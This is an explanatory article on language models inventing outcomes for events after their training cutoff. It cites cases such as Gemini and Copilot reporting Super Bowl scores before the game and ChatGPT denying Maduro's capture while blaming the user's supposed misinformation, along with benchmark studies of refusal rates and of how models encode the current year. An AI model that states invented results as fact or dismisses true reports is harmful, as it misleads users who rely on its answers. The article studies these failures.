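# Confabulated answers about events after a language model's knowledge cutoff

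## What counts as a confabulated answer about a later event

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learns from text that ends at some date, but users also ask about elections, matches and deaths that came later. The model may decline to answer, offer a forecast, or confabulate, meaning that it reports an invented outcome as settled fact.

One much-shared case concerns Super Bowl LVIII, the American football championship game that the Kansas City Chiefs and the San Francisco 49ers played in Las Vegas on 11 February 2024. Before the game, reporters at TechCrunch found Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot describing it as over. Gemini favoured the Chiefs and supplied player statistics, while Copilot gave the 49ers a 24–21 win, according to Geo.tv (2024), which relayed the TechCrunch report. MSPoweruser's *Gemini revealed the score of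 the Super Bowl* includes one of Gemini's figures, 286 rushing yards for the Chiefs' quarterback, Patrick Mahomes, which is an implausible total for a player who mostly throws. The South African technology site htxt reported that in Copilot's account the 49ers' quarterback, Brock Purdy, "rallied" his underdog team to an upset. The Chiefs actually won 25–22 in overtime after Mahomes led a comeback.

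Another invented result circulated on Reddit. A user had asked a chatbot for the betting odds and got back a final score, 49ers 34, Chiefs 28, for a game supposedly played the day before. htxt and MSPoweruser attribute this reply to Gemini. The sports broadcaster NESN (2024) attributes it to ChatGPT, perhaps because the screenshot appeared on a Reddit forum named after ChatGPT. If Gemini did produce it, the same product named both teams as winners of the same unplayed game, in separate replies. The reply gave the correct current date and the correct teams, but the model made up the result.

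None of these accounts gives the date when either model's training data ended, but the date hardly matters here because the game had not taken place and no text recorded who won.

### Training, the cutoff and the system prompt

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they use an enormous quantity of text to adjust the model's internal numbers, step by step, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Most of its information about subjects such as popes and football comes from this stage. In post-training, they fine-tune the model on example answers and on judgments of which answers are better, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The model can also learn at this stage when to say that it does not know.

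The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. People can ask a model questions well after that date. The version of ChatGPT that Wired tested in January 2026 had a cutoff of September 2024, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

A model may also know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The firm upper limit is the release date, since developers rarely change a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) after that. Careful researchers therefore leave a margin after the cutoff, so that they don't mistake recall for a lucky guess about a later event.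 *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a study of forecasting with two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two of Meta's Llama models, used only questions that cleared a 31-day buffer after each assumed cutoff.

A system prompt, which is text that the developer places ahead of the user's first message, can also supply newer facts. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses one to provide the current date in its own apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Those prompts do not apply to Claude's programming interface, so the same model may have today's date in one of those apps but not in another developer's software. Without the date, the model can't tell which week a question such as "who won last week?" refers to.

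### Five responses to one question

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. Suppose that in June 2025 someone asks a model, "Who succeeded Pope Francis?" The model's training data ends in 2024, and it has no search tool. The replies below are hypothetical.

| Response | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Abstention | "My training data ends in 2024 and I have no record of a successor to Francis. A current news source will have the answer." |
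| Labelled forecast | "I can't know the result. Going by the field as it stood in 2024, I would give Cardinal Pietro Parolin about a 25% chance." |
| Confabulation | "Cardinal Pietro Parolin succeeded Francis. The conclave elected him on its fourth ballot, and he took the name John XXIV." |
| Stale answer | "The pope is Francis, who has led the Catholic Church since March 2013." |
| Denial | "Francis has no successor, because he is still pope. You may have seen a false report of his death." |

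The forecast and the confabulation name the same man and may well come from the same guess. From the forecast, the reader learns that the model doesn't know the outcome and roughly how far to rely on the guess. The confabulation leaves out that information and adds a ballot count and a papal name, which nothing in the model's data could support and which make the reply read like a news report. Sometimes the form of the question makes it clear that the answer is a forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* the models received a question, the rules for settling it and a forecast date, and had to return a single probability, which is hard to mistake for a report of what happened.

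Abstention is less clearly defined than the table suggests. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model to sort replies into abstentions and answers. The model's instructions define abstention broadly, to include "I don't know", expressions of high uncertainty, stated assumptions and objections to the question itself. Under that definition, a heavily hedged forecast could count as an abstention, and so could a denial, because it objects to the question. Comparing abstention rates across studies therefore requires checking what each study's graders counted as abstention.

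Stale answers, which were once true and so belong in a separate class, are easy to find. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists at 22 public broadcasters grade four chatbots' replies to questions about the news. Asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis in at least one test. Copilot named him in an answer that also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, and Copilot answered a question about Portugal's legislative elections with the 2024 results, although the country had voted again a month earlier. Stale answers don't always result from the cutoff. The EBU traced some errors to old web pages that the chatbots had used as sources, and others to up-to-date pages that they had misrepresented.

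Denying a later event goes a step further, because it tells a user who has the facts right that they are wrong. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* excerpts a test in which Wired asked several chatbots the same question about the capture that morning. "That didn't happen," ChatGPT replied. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question without such trouble. He also notes that ChatGPT went on to blame the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. That explanation was itself a confabulation, because the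 model had no evidence about what the user had read.

The cutoff alone does not explain the Maduro denials. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, and CJR concludes that the system had earlier gone wrong because it failed to search. Another denial has no clear link to a cutoff. In June 2025 Gemini called it "a misconception" that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, though two had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. The EBU treats that reply as over-confidence and does not say where it came from.

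### Three situations behind the question

A good response depends on what has happened, which a model without search often cannot determine. The event may have taken place since the cutoff, like Maduro's capture. It may not have happened yet, like the Super Bowl when the Reddit user asked for odds. Or the questioner may have made it up, by mistake, as a joke or as a test. In all three cases, the model's training data contains no outcome for the event.

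The easiest of these cases to handle is an event that has not happened yet, provided that the model has the current date and the event has a published schedule. A model with both can work out that there is no result, then give a useful, clearly labelled forecast, as the Reddit user asked: "The game is today, so nobody has won it. I have no live betting odds, but I would put it close to even." Models can also make the opposite error and treat a decided event as still open. The EBU found that in May 2025 Gemini and ChatGPT each wrote about Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, which would have suited a forecast made in 2024, but he was already back in office.

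If the event has already happened, the model should give its latest information, say what date it goes up to, and leave open what has happened since. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), written for a model with a stated cutoff at the end of June 2026, asks for roughly this. For questions such as who holds an office, the model should give what it knows from before the cutoff, note that this may be out of date, and point to web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify, and if it has no real basis for a fact, it should say it doesn't know instead of guessing. In the Wired test, a good answer from ChatGPT would have been something like, "Maduro was president when my data ended in September 2024. I can't tell what has happened since, so please check the news." Perplexity's reply included the date, which CJR concedes made it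 technically accurate, but it was still a bad answer because it dismissed the user's premise.

(These are instructions, of course, and no proof of what the model does. Anthropic also notes that the published prompts are one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.)

Invented events are a harder case, because neither a real event after the cutoff nor an imaginary one appears in the training data. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) handles them according to the date in the question. In its training recipe, a model is given a stated cutoff of December 2035 and asked about made-up disasters and tournaments. Each question has a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model towards the preferred one. For an invented event dated 2030 to 2035, which is within the period the training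 covers, the preferred answer says that there is no record of it and may add a vague, clearly labelled hypothesis. For one dated 2036 or later, the preferred answer says that the event falls after the cutoff and the model cannot answer. In both cases, the dispreferred answer is a confident invention.

A disaster big enough to ask about would normally have been written about, so if one supposedly happened well before the cutoff and the model has no record of it, that is evidence that it didn't happen. After the cutoff, a missing record is expected whether or not the event happened. Suppose a model whose data ends in June 2026 is asked about the fishing clauses of an imaginary Treaty of Tromsø, supposedly signed that September. A good reply would be: "I have no record of this treaty. It would fall after my training data ends, so I can't say whether it exists or what is in it." A model that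 denied every unfamiliar event would be right about the treaty but wrong about Maduro's capture, while one that accepted every premise would be right about the capture but would have to make up the fishing clauses.

Developers can use the system prompt to inform a model about particular events after its cutoff. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The system prompt for another model, Claude Opus 5, includes these facts, a note that they postdate its training data, and an instruction not to deny them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage that August. The model can use this information to confirm what happened, but the prompt covers only the events that the company thought to include.

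### Why a correct guess still counts, and why this word

Gemini favoured the Chiefs, who went on to win, but its account of the game was still a confabulation because the game had not yet been played. A system that invents the winner of a two-team final at random will be right half the time, and a reader cannot tell which of its answers are correct. An answer is a confabulation if it claims knowledge the model does not have, even if the answer later turns out to match reality. A forecast that turns out wrong is not a confabulation, so someone who gave the 49ers a 55% chance that morning favoured the losing team without making anything up.

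*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) applies a similar rule in its experiments. When a test gives the model no evidence, the model should abstain, and any other response counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. This rule is stricter than the definition of confabulation because it would also count a labelled forecast as a hallucination. That seems too strict for questions about the future, which people ask in order to get an estimate.

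Press coverage of the Super Bowl shows how easy these categories are to confuse. At halftime, with the 49ers ahead 10–3, NESN was still treating the 34–28 reply as a prediction that might come true, although the reply had described a finished game. TechCrunch had put similar questions to ChatGPT and got no answer, but htxt mistakenly listed this among the fabrications.

Psychiatrists speak of confabulation when patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with invented recollections and have no wish to mislead anyone. The term fits what Gemini and Copilot wrote, which was fluent, specific and unfounded, but it does not imply that a model remembers as a person does. "Lie" would be the wrong word, because a liar believes one thing and says another in order to deceive, and there was not yet any true result to conceal.

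"Hallucination" is the more common term, but it is too broad. Writers use it for both fabricated court cases and misquoted articles. In an example from the EBU, Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement about a strike in Birmingham but still put it in quotation marks. A model can misquote a source even when it has the correct text, whereas it invents a Super Bowl score when no source exists or none has reached it.

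## How often models answer when they cannot know

An ordinary accuracy score can't show how often a model makes up an outcome, because "I don't know" and an invented football result both score zero. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked 35 models 1,713 questions about the news of 2021 to 2025, and recorded both the quality of the answers and how often each model declined to give one. The study mainly aimed to find out where each model's training data ends, which developers often state vaguely or not at all, but the refusal counts are the more useful result for studying confabulation.

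### Questions nobody could have answered in advance

The researchers started from about 80,000 news items, grouped each day's items by topic, and chose stories carried by an average of ten outlets. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, turned the articles into about 8,400 candidate questions. People read all of them and threw out four in five, keeping only questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the press reported the event.

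"On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" is a suitable test question because nobody knew beforehand that the actor would die on 8 January 2024. A question about the score of Andy Murray's match against Matteo Berrettini at the 2023 Australian Open is suitable for the same reason. The date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022 is unsuitable because any calendar gives it, and so is the date of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral, because the palace announced it in advance.

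The filter is imperfect. For example, one question is who won the 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. As with the Super Bowl, a blind guess will be right half the time, and here it counts as knowledge when it is right.

Every model received the same instructions, which ask for a concise answer without comments and add, "Don't speculate. If you don't know the answer, simply write 'I don't know'." This makes abstaining very easy, but the ban on comments also prevents a model from labelling its answer as a forecast or mentioning its cutoff. A model that would have hedged in an ordinary chat must therefore either state an answer without qualification or abstain.

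DeepSeek-V3 then scored each reply 0 if it had nothing in common with the reference answer, 1 if it matched part of it, and 2 if it matched fully. Two people also graded 500 questions, and their agreement with the model was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate pass, DeepSeek-V3 flagged refusals and evasive replies. The two people did not check these flags.

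### Finding the point where knowledge stops

The meaning of a refusal depends on whether the event came before or after the model's cutoff, and the cutoff date that a developer states is only approximate. Pęzik and colleagues estimate the cutoff from the scores, ordered by event date. For most models, the scores are fairly high over the years that the training data covers and then fall towards 0. They use an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) to look for the dates at which the average score shifts.

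Suppose someone proposes a list of breaks. The breaks cut the series into segments, and each segment has its own mean. PELT measures how badly those means fit the scores, usually by squaring each score's distance from its segment's mean and adding up the squares. Extra breaks never make the fit worse. With a break after every question it would be perfect, and useless, so the algorithm charges a fixed penalty for each break and picks the list with the lowest total:

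total cost = sum of (score − segment mean)² + penalty × number of breaks

If eight questions have scores of 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 and each break adds a penalty of 2, the mean with no break is 1 and the squared deviations from it add up to 6. A break after the fourth score gives means of 1.75 and 0.25 and reduces the sum to 1.5. With one penalty the total is 3.5, which is lower than 6, so the break is worth adding. The best second break would reduce the sum only to 1.25, for a total of 5.25 with two penalties. PELT would therefore report one changepoint, after the fourth question.

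With 1,713 scores, there are too many possible lists of breaks to try one by one. PELT works through the series from left to right, and at each question it finds the best way to divide the scores so far, reusing the results for earlier questions. It also drops a possible position for the latest break once no later score could make it the best choice, which saves a lot of time without changing the answer. PELT doesn't need to be given the number of breaks in advance, so it can return one, several or none.

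The breaks in Grok-4's scores fall on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, close to xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. The scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b drop in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, its answer was September 2021, yet it attempted about two-thirds of the questions about events after September 2023.

Many models also have an earlier break, where they lose some of their knowledge. The researchers suggest that these breaks may correspond to separate stages of training, such as a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and a later update with less data. That may be right for some models, but eleven of them, from nine developers, have their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data within eight days of each other. Harder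 questions from March 2023 onwards, or a gap in web data that the companies share, seem likelier explanations. On Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues' live *LLMLagBench* leaderboard, even the score of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, falls from 1.71 for February 2023 to 1.11 for March. The last break is a better guide to the cutoff, because scores after it stay close to zero.

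### Refusals before and after the cutoff

The table gives refusal rates for six models on either side of the last break.

| Model | Last break | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | June 2024 | about 26% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | December 2024 | 29% until February 2023, then 47% | 95% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | January 2025 | 6.5% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | May 2024 | about 1% | 46% |
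| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | September 2023 | 6% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | January 2024 | 0.4% | 13% |

(The two earlier figures marked "about" are estimates. They come from each model's overall refusal rate, on the assumption that the questions are spread evenly over time. The same sum lands within two points of the published rates for Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b.)

All six models refused more often after the break, so each responds in some way to the lack of data, but how strongly they respond varies widely. PELT found at least one break for 34 of the 35 models. After the last break, 13 of the 34 refused at least 90% of questions, and the median refusal rate was about 85%. Only five refused fewer than half: the two Gemma models, gpt-oss-120b, the smaller gpt-oss-20b (28%) and Mixtral 8x22B (39%), an open model from the French company Mistral.

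Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models refuse less and so are more prone to confabulate about recent events. This mostly holds within a model family, although the differences are often slight. Llama 3.1 refused 86% of questions at 70 billion parameters and 81% at 8 billion, and GPT-4o refused 99% against 96% for GPT-4o mini. Only Gemma has a large gap. Across families, size is a poor guide to how often a model refuses. Ministral 8B refused 92% of the questions after its break, while gpt-oss-120b, fifteen times as large, refused a third of them. Refusal rates also differ between models from the same developer, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma, or OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss.

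A cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, while Grok-4 refused 6.5% up to its first break. Claude's average score was also lower, at 1.25 against 1.67. But a refusal scores zero, and dividing each average by the share of questions attempted gives about 1.75 for Claude and 1.79 for Grok, so the two models did almost equally well on the questions they chose to answer. Claude's attempts between February 2023 and December 2024 also average 1.75, although it refused nearly half the questions from that period. A steady average is what one would expect if Claude declines mostly when it doesn't know. These numbers don't show how many of the refused questions it could have got right, so for events before February 2023 the share could be anywhere from zero to 29% of all questions.

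For some other models, a high refusal rate doesn't indicate good judgment. Ministral 8B refused 80% of all the questions, including most of those about 2021 and 2022, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small model from Alibaba, refused 87%. Qwen averaged 0.04 over the whole period and stayed so low throughout that PELT found no break. These models rarely confabulate about events after the cutoff, but they're hardly more useful for questions about events before it.

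### How many of the answers were wrong

A model can't have confabulated on more questions than it attempted, and the share it attempted is 100% minus its refusal rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore confabulated on at most 1% of questions after its last break. Gemma 3 4B attempted 87.4%, which is too high a limit to be informative, so judging how often it confabulated also requires its average score.

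If refusals score 0, wrong answers (attempts that scored 0) make up between *a* − *m* and *a* − *m*/2 of all the questions, where *a* is the share of questions attempted and *m* is the mean score over all the questions. The lower bound applies if every answer that scored above zero earned 1 point, because those answers then make up *m* of the questions. The upper bound applies if they all earned 2 points, because they then make up *m*/2.

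Gemma 3 4B attempted 87.4% of the questions and averaged 0.14 after its break. At most 14% of its replies scored above zero, so it gave wrong answers to between 73% (87.4 − 14) and about 80% of the questions. gpt-oss-120b attempted 67.8% and averaged 0.19, so it gave wrong answers to between 49% and 58%.

| Model | Attempted after the break | Mean score | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts |
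|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.4% | 0.14 | 73–80% | 84–92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8% | 0.19 | 49–58% | 72–86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9% | 0.13 | 41–47% | 76–88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 0–2% | too few attempts to say |

Grok-4's last break falls on January 1, 2025, so its 2025 score on the live leaderboard, 0.04, can replace the missing average. The model attempted 23% of the questions and answered about 20% of all questions incorrectly.

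The three open models differed considerably in how often they attempted an answer about a post-cutoff event, but much less in how often those answers were wrong. For each model, at least 72% of attempted answers were wrong, even with the two-player matches counted in its favour. A model that refuses more often gives fewer wrong answers, but the answers it does give are not much more reliable.

DeepSeek-V3's grading errors probably make these lower limits too low. For example, one question asks when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). Pęzik and colleagues warn that if a model replies that he is still alive, the grader could give this wrong answer a high score because it is reasonable given older data. Some questions after the breaks also concern events that the training data may have covered, since Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for Gemma 3 and OpenAI gives July 2024 for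 gpt-oss. But scores stayed low on questions about 2025 alone, where Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.14 and gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.11.

The cutoff explains only some of these wrong answers. Before its break, Gemma 3 4B attempted nearly every question and averaged only 0.36, so it answered between 64% and 82% of the questions wrongly even though the events fell within its training period. After the break, the range was 73–80%. A user who asks this model about obscure news will get an invented answer most of the time, whatever the date. The cutoff makes a clearer difference for gpt-oss-120b, which got between 23% and 62% of its attempts wrong before the break and at least 72% after it.

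Not every wrong answer is a confabulation. A stale answer, a denial (as in the Foreman example) or a garbled memory of something in the training data can also score 0, and the researchers don't sort the failures by kind. Their questions leave little room for stale answers, though. Unlike "Who is the German chancellor?", the question of who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 has no earlier answer, so a model that names someone has to make the name up. Most of the wrong answers after the cutoff are therefore probably confabulations, but this is a judgment based on the type of question, not a count.

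Models give outdated answers more readily when the question isn't about recent events. In a separate test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed treatment or other intervention. The model applied older, less strict American standards without expressing doubt, although the European Union had adopted that value as its limit in February 2024. LLMLagBench's dated questions would not detect this kind of error.

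The study also compares Mistral Small 3.2 with a model from PLLuM, a family of Polish language models, that was made by training Mistral Small further. On 252 post-cutoff questions, the PLLuM model got full marks 20 times, a score of 1 about 27 times and a 0 about 205 times. Mistral Small refused nearly all the questions about 2025, and the 15 answers it attempted were all wrong. The extra training evidently made the model less likely to refuse. Ranking the two by average score would still put the PLLuM model first, because its guesses earned about 0.27 per question and Mistral Small's refusals earned nothing.

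### What happens without an invitation to abstain

Few people tell a chatbot not to speculate when they ask it a question. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt closer to ordinary use. The prompt tells the model to answer the question, mentions the region if necessary, and asks for a reply in the form "Answer: your answer", but never mentions not knowing. The 11,236 questions come from news reports that Wikipedia cites on its pages about particular years, such as "2021 in China". GPT-4o wrote the questions and judged the replies. All five models tested had cutoffs in 2023, and their accuracy fell as follows.

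| Model | Events of 2022 | Events of 2023 | Events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral Large | 64% | 39% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59% | 25% | 11% |
| Qwen2 70B | 56% | 27% | 17% |
| Sabiá-3 | 56% | 27% | 12% |

The judge's instructions were to mark refusals as incorrect, so the accuracy figures can't show whether a drop of this size came from invented answers, abstentions or both.

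The comparison is more direct for GPT-4o, because both teams tested the same version, from August 2024. It got 14% of TiEBe's 2024 questions right, so it must have answered at least that share of them. In LLMLagBench, it answered about 1% of the questions after its break in October 2023. Part of the difference comes from the questions. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid overly specific questions when it wrote the TiEBe set, and nobody removed those that a well-informed reader could guess. But LLMLagBench's invitation to say "I don't know" very likely matters too, and if it does, the benchmark's refusal rates overstate how often the same models decline to answer in ordinary use.

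Some tests also don't let a model abstain. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes *Daily Oracle*, a forecasting test with more than 31,000 true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from news articles of 2020 to 2024. All are phrased as questions about the future ("Will the House Energy and Commerce Committee vote unanimously…?"). A model must answer yes or no, or pick one of four possible outcomes, so its answer is a forecast and not a confabulation. Between January 2020 and December 2024, performance fell by an average of about 22% on the true/false questions and 11% on the multiple-choice ones, but these figures don't measure how often a model would have declined to answer if it could.

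*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models who would hold various posts in 2050, in questions such as who "was" president of the United States on a given day that year, and counted only "Unknown" as correct. GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2% of the time. The Llama models that appear in both tests did worse here than in LLMLagBench, although this test looks much easier because a model doesn't need to know its cutoff date to see that 2050 hasn't happened. Llama 3.1 8B scored 22% here and refused 81% of the time in LLMLagBench, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 68% and refused 96% of the time. The marking may partly explain the lower scores, since it required an exact match. A model that declined in other words could fail, as could one that named the current office-holder. Model size again did not predict the result, since Qwen2.5 scored 98% with 7 billion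 parameters and 84% with 72 billion.

GPT-4o scores 99% in both LLMLagBench and *EvolveBench*. Its behaviour in TiEBe shows that a model can be this cautious when the prompt or the date makes the difficulty obvious and still answer a fair number of unanswerable questions when neither does.

### Newer models

LLMLagBench reports refusal rates only for models released in or before August 2025. The live leaderboard adds a few later ones, but as of late August 2026 it had none from 2026. The newest were Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025, and Mistral Large, from December 2025. The leaderboard also included GPT-5.

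Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 1.68 on the events of 2024, higher than Grok-4, and 0.02 on those of 2025. At most 2% of its answers about 2025 can have scored above zero, but the average doesn't show whether the rest were refusals or inventions. The same uncertainty applies to GPT-5, which averaged 0.07, and Mistral Large, which averaged 0.03. Good recall of earlier years is not evidence that a model will decline to answer questions about later events. Grok-4 had the highest average of the 35 models in the original study but still answered nearly a quarter of the questions whose answers it could not have known.

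The monthly scores of these newer models also decline over several months, which suggests that a single cutoff date is too simple. The leaderboard lists August 2025 as Anthropic's stated cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model's average falls from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09 for January 2025, 0.62 for February and 0.21 for March, and is close to zero from June onwards. GPT-5 has a stated cutoff at the end of September 2024, but its scores start to fall in July of that year and are still 0.36 for October and 0.29 for November. For several months around the cutoff, a model may have learned from a few early reports about an event and none of the later ones. If it refuses to answer questions about those months, it may withhold something it knows, but if it answers, it may mix a few real details with invented ones.

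## How a model represents the current year

A model asked about a 2025 election has to compare 2025 with the end of its training data to determine whether the election is beyond that data. It also has to compare 2025 with the current date to determine whether the election has a result yet.

A language model can't determine the current date from its training data alone. It learns from news reports written in 2012 and in 2022, and both use "this year" to mean the year they were written. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3, whose pretraining data ran through 2024, without an internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its replies rejected 2025 as the current year and accused him of trickery until it got online.

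In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford looked for the source of such confusion. They measured which year a model treats as current by the verb tense it uses with a given year and by the year it states when asked. The two measures often agree, but they reflect different stages of training, and changing one has little effect on the other.

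### The year at which the tense changes

After the words "In 1960 there", a language model will most likely continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it will more likely continue with "will", "is" or "are". The associative current year is the point where the balance tips, which is the first year *y* for which

P(was or were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are or will | "In *y* there")

For example, the past-tense verbs might get 60% of the probability for 2021, 50% for 2022 and 35% for 2023, while the three present and future verbs get 30%, 40% and 55%. The associative current year would then be 2023. Present and future verbs count together because English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". On average, the five verbs account for more than 90% of the next-word probability.

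Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The associative year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which finds the month whose versions of Wikipedia articles a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data runs to December 2023, the tense changed at 2022, while the older method gave May 2019.

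The estimated current year was a year or two too early for eight of the 13 models and too late for only one, probably because people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the training data has relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but moved the estimate for one model to January 2029.

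The tense seems to come directly from the statistics of the training text. OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data, so the researchers could count how often each verb directly followed "In [year] there". In the large web collection used for the first stage of pretraining, the counts switched to present and future tense at 2020. In the smaller collection used for the second stage, they switched at 2024. The year at which the models switched also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter version and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

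This sense of time depends on the prompt giving the year as a number. When the researchers named an event instead, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the past tense dominated, even though those games took place in 2026, after the OLMo 2 models' data ended. The past tense also dominated for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, and post-training strengthened this preference. Sentences that begin this way usually describe past events, and the models may have learned only that pattern. But users also tend to ask about events by name, without giving the year.

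### The year a model states

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the declarative current year by giving a model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaging the years in its replies. Base models did badly. At the end of pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts, and gave its chosen years a probability of only about 6%. Its associative year was already 2023 by then, so it had learned from the text which tense goes with 2022 but had not learned to state the current year.

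The answers changed after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the first step of post-training. Both OLMo 2 models then answered 2023 every time, with a probability of 50 to 60%. That year was also the most frequent in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with altered data to find the cause of the change. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the small model still gave one consistent answer, but it was 2021. When they shifted all years in the data by a constant, the answer shifted too, and adding 200 produced the answer 2223. Learning to follow instructions apparently makes the model give a single year consistently, and the years in the examples largely determine which one. The year a model gives is therefore weak evidence of where its data ends, much like the wrong cutoff that gpt-oss-120b gave for itself.

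### Inside the model

For each token (a word or part of one), a model computes a long list of numbers and revises it layer by layer. The Stanford group searched those lists in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of the numbers, that controls the tense. To test a direction, the researchers run the model on "In 1960, there" and, separately, on "In 2040, there". They then copy the value along that direction from the 2040 run into the 1960 run and change nothing else. If the direction controls the tense, the model should continue the sentence about 1960 as though it were about the future.

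They found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. A randomly chosen direction produced the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs where both years called for the same tense anyway. Numbers from sums, such as the 1066 in "50 * 2 + 1066 is", could also switch the tense when transplanted in an early layer, but did so much less often in later ones. The direction therefore seems to track four-digit numbers in general in early layers and to become specific to dates only in later ones.

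The model appears to retrieve a tense for 1960 much as it recalls a fact like the capital of France, without first working out today's date and comparing 1960 with it. If so, this would explain why telling the model a different date has so little effect on its tenses.

The researchers used a cruder method for the stated year. They set the output of a few layers at one token to zero and measured how much this changed the probability of a year beginning with, for example, "202". The tokens and layers that mattered depended on whether the prompt was "What is the current year?", "Current year:" or a request for today's date. Often the most influential token was the first one in the prompt, whatever it was. When they applied the same method to the tense task, they again found that the year token mattered.

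Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that no consistent mechanism produces the year a model states. Some of this contrast comes from the tasks themselves. "In 1960 there" contains a year for the model to classify, while "What is the current year?" contains none, so researchers have no obvious place to look. The group also didn't run the more sensitive transplant test on the stated year, and failing to find a common pathway in one model doesn't rule one out.

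### Attempts to change the year

A developer who wants a model to account for the passage of time would need to change both its stated year and its associative year. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three approaches on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model: putting the year in the system prompt, fine-tuning on data with shifted years, and editing a small set of weights directly. Each cell in the table gives the stated year, then the associative year.

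| Method | Target 1988 | Target 2029 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, specially tuned model | 1988 / 2022 | 2029 / 2029 | 2223 / 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2029 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2029 | 2022 / 2223 |

The researchers fine-tuned a model with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, then tested it with 2023 replaced by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model gave the right year in 94.6% of cases, although its fine-tuning had used only 2023 in that line. Its associative year matched in 1.7% of cases. (Another table in the study gives 94.0% and 2.0% for the same model.) Without this fine-tuning, the model gave the right year about half the time, and its associative year matched in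 1.4% of cases.

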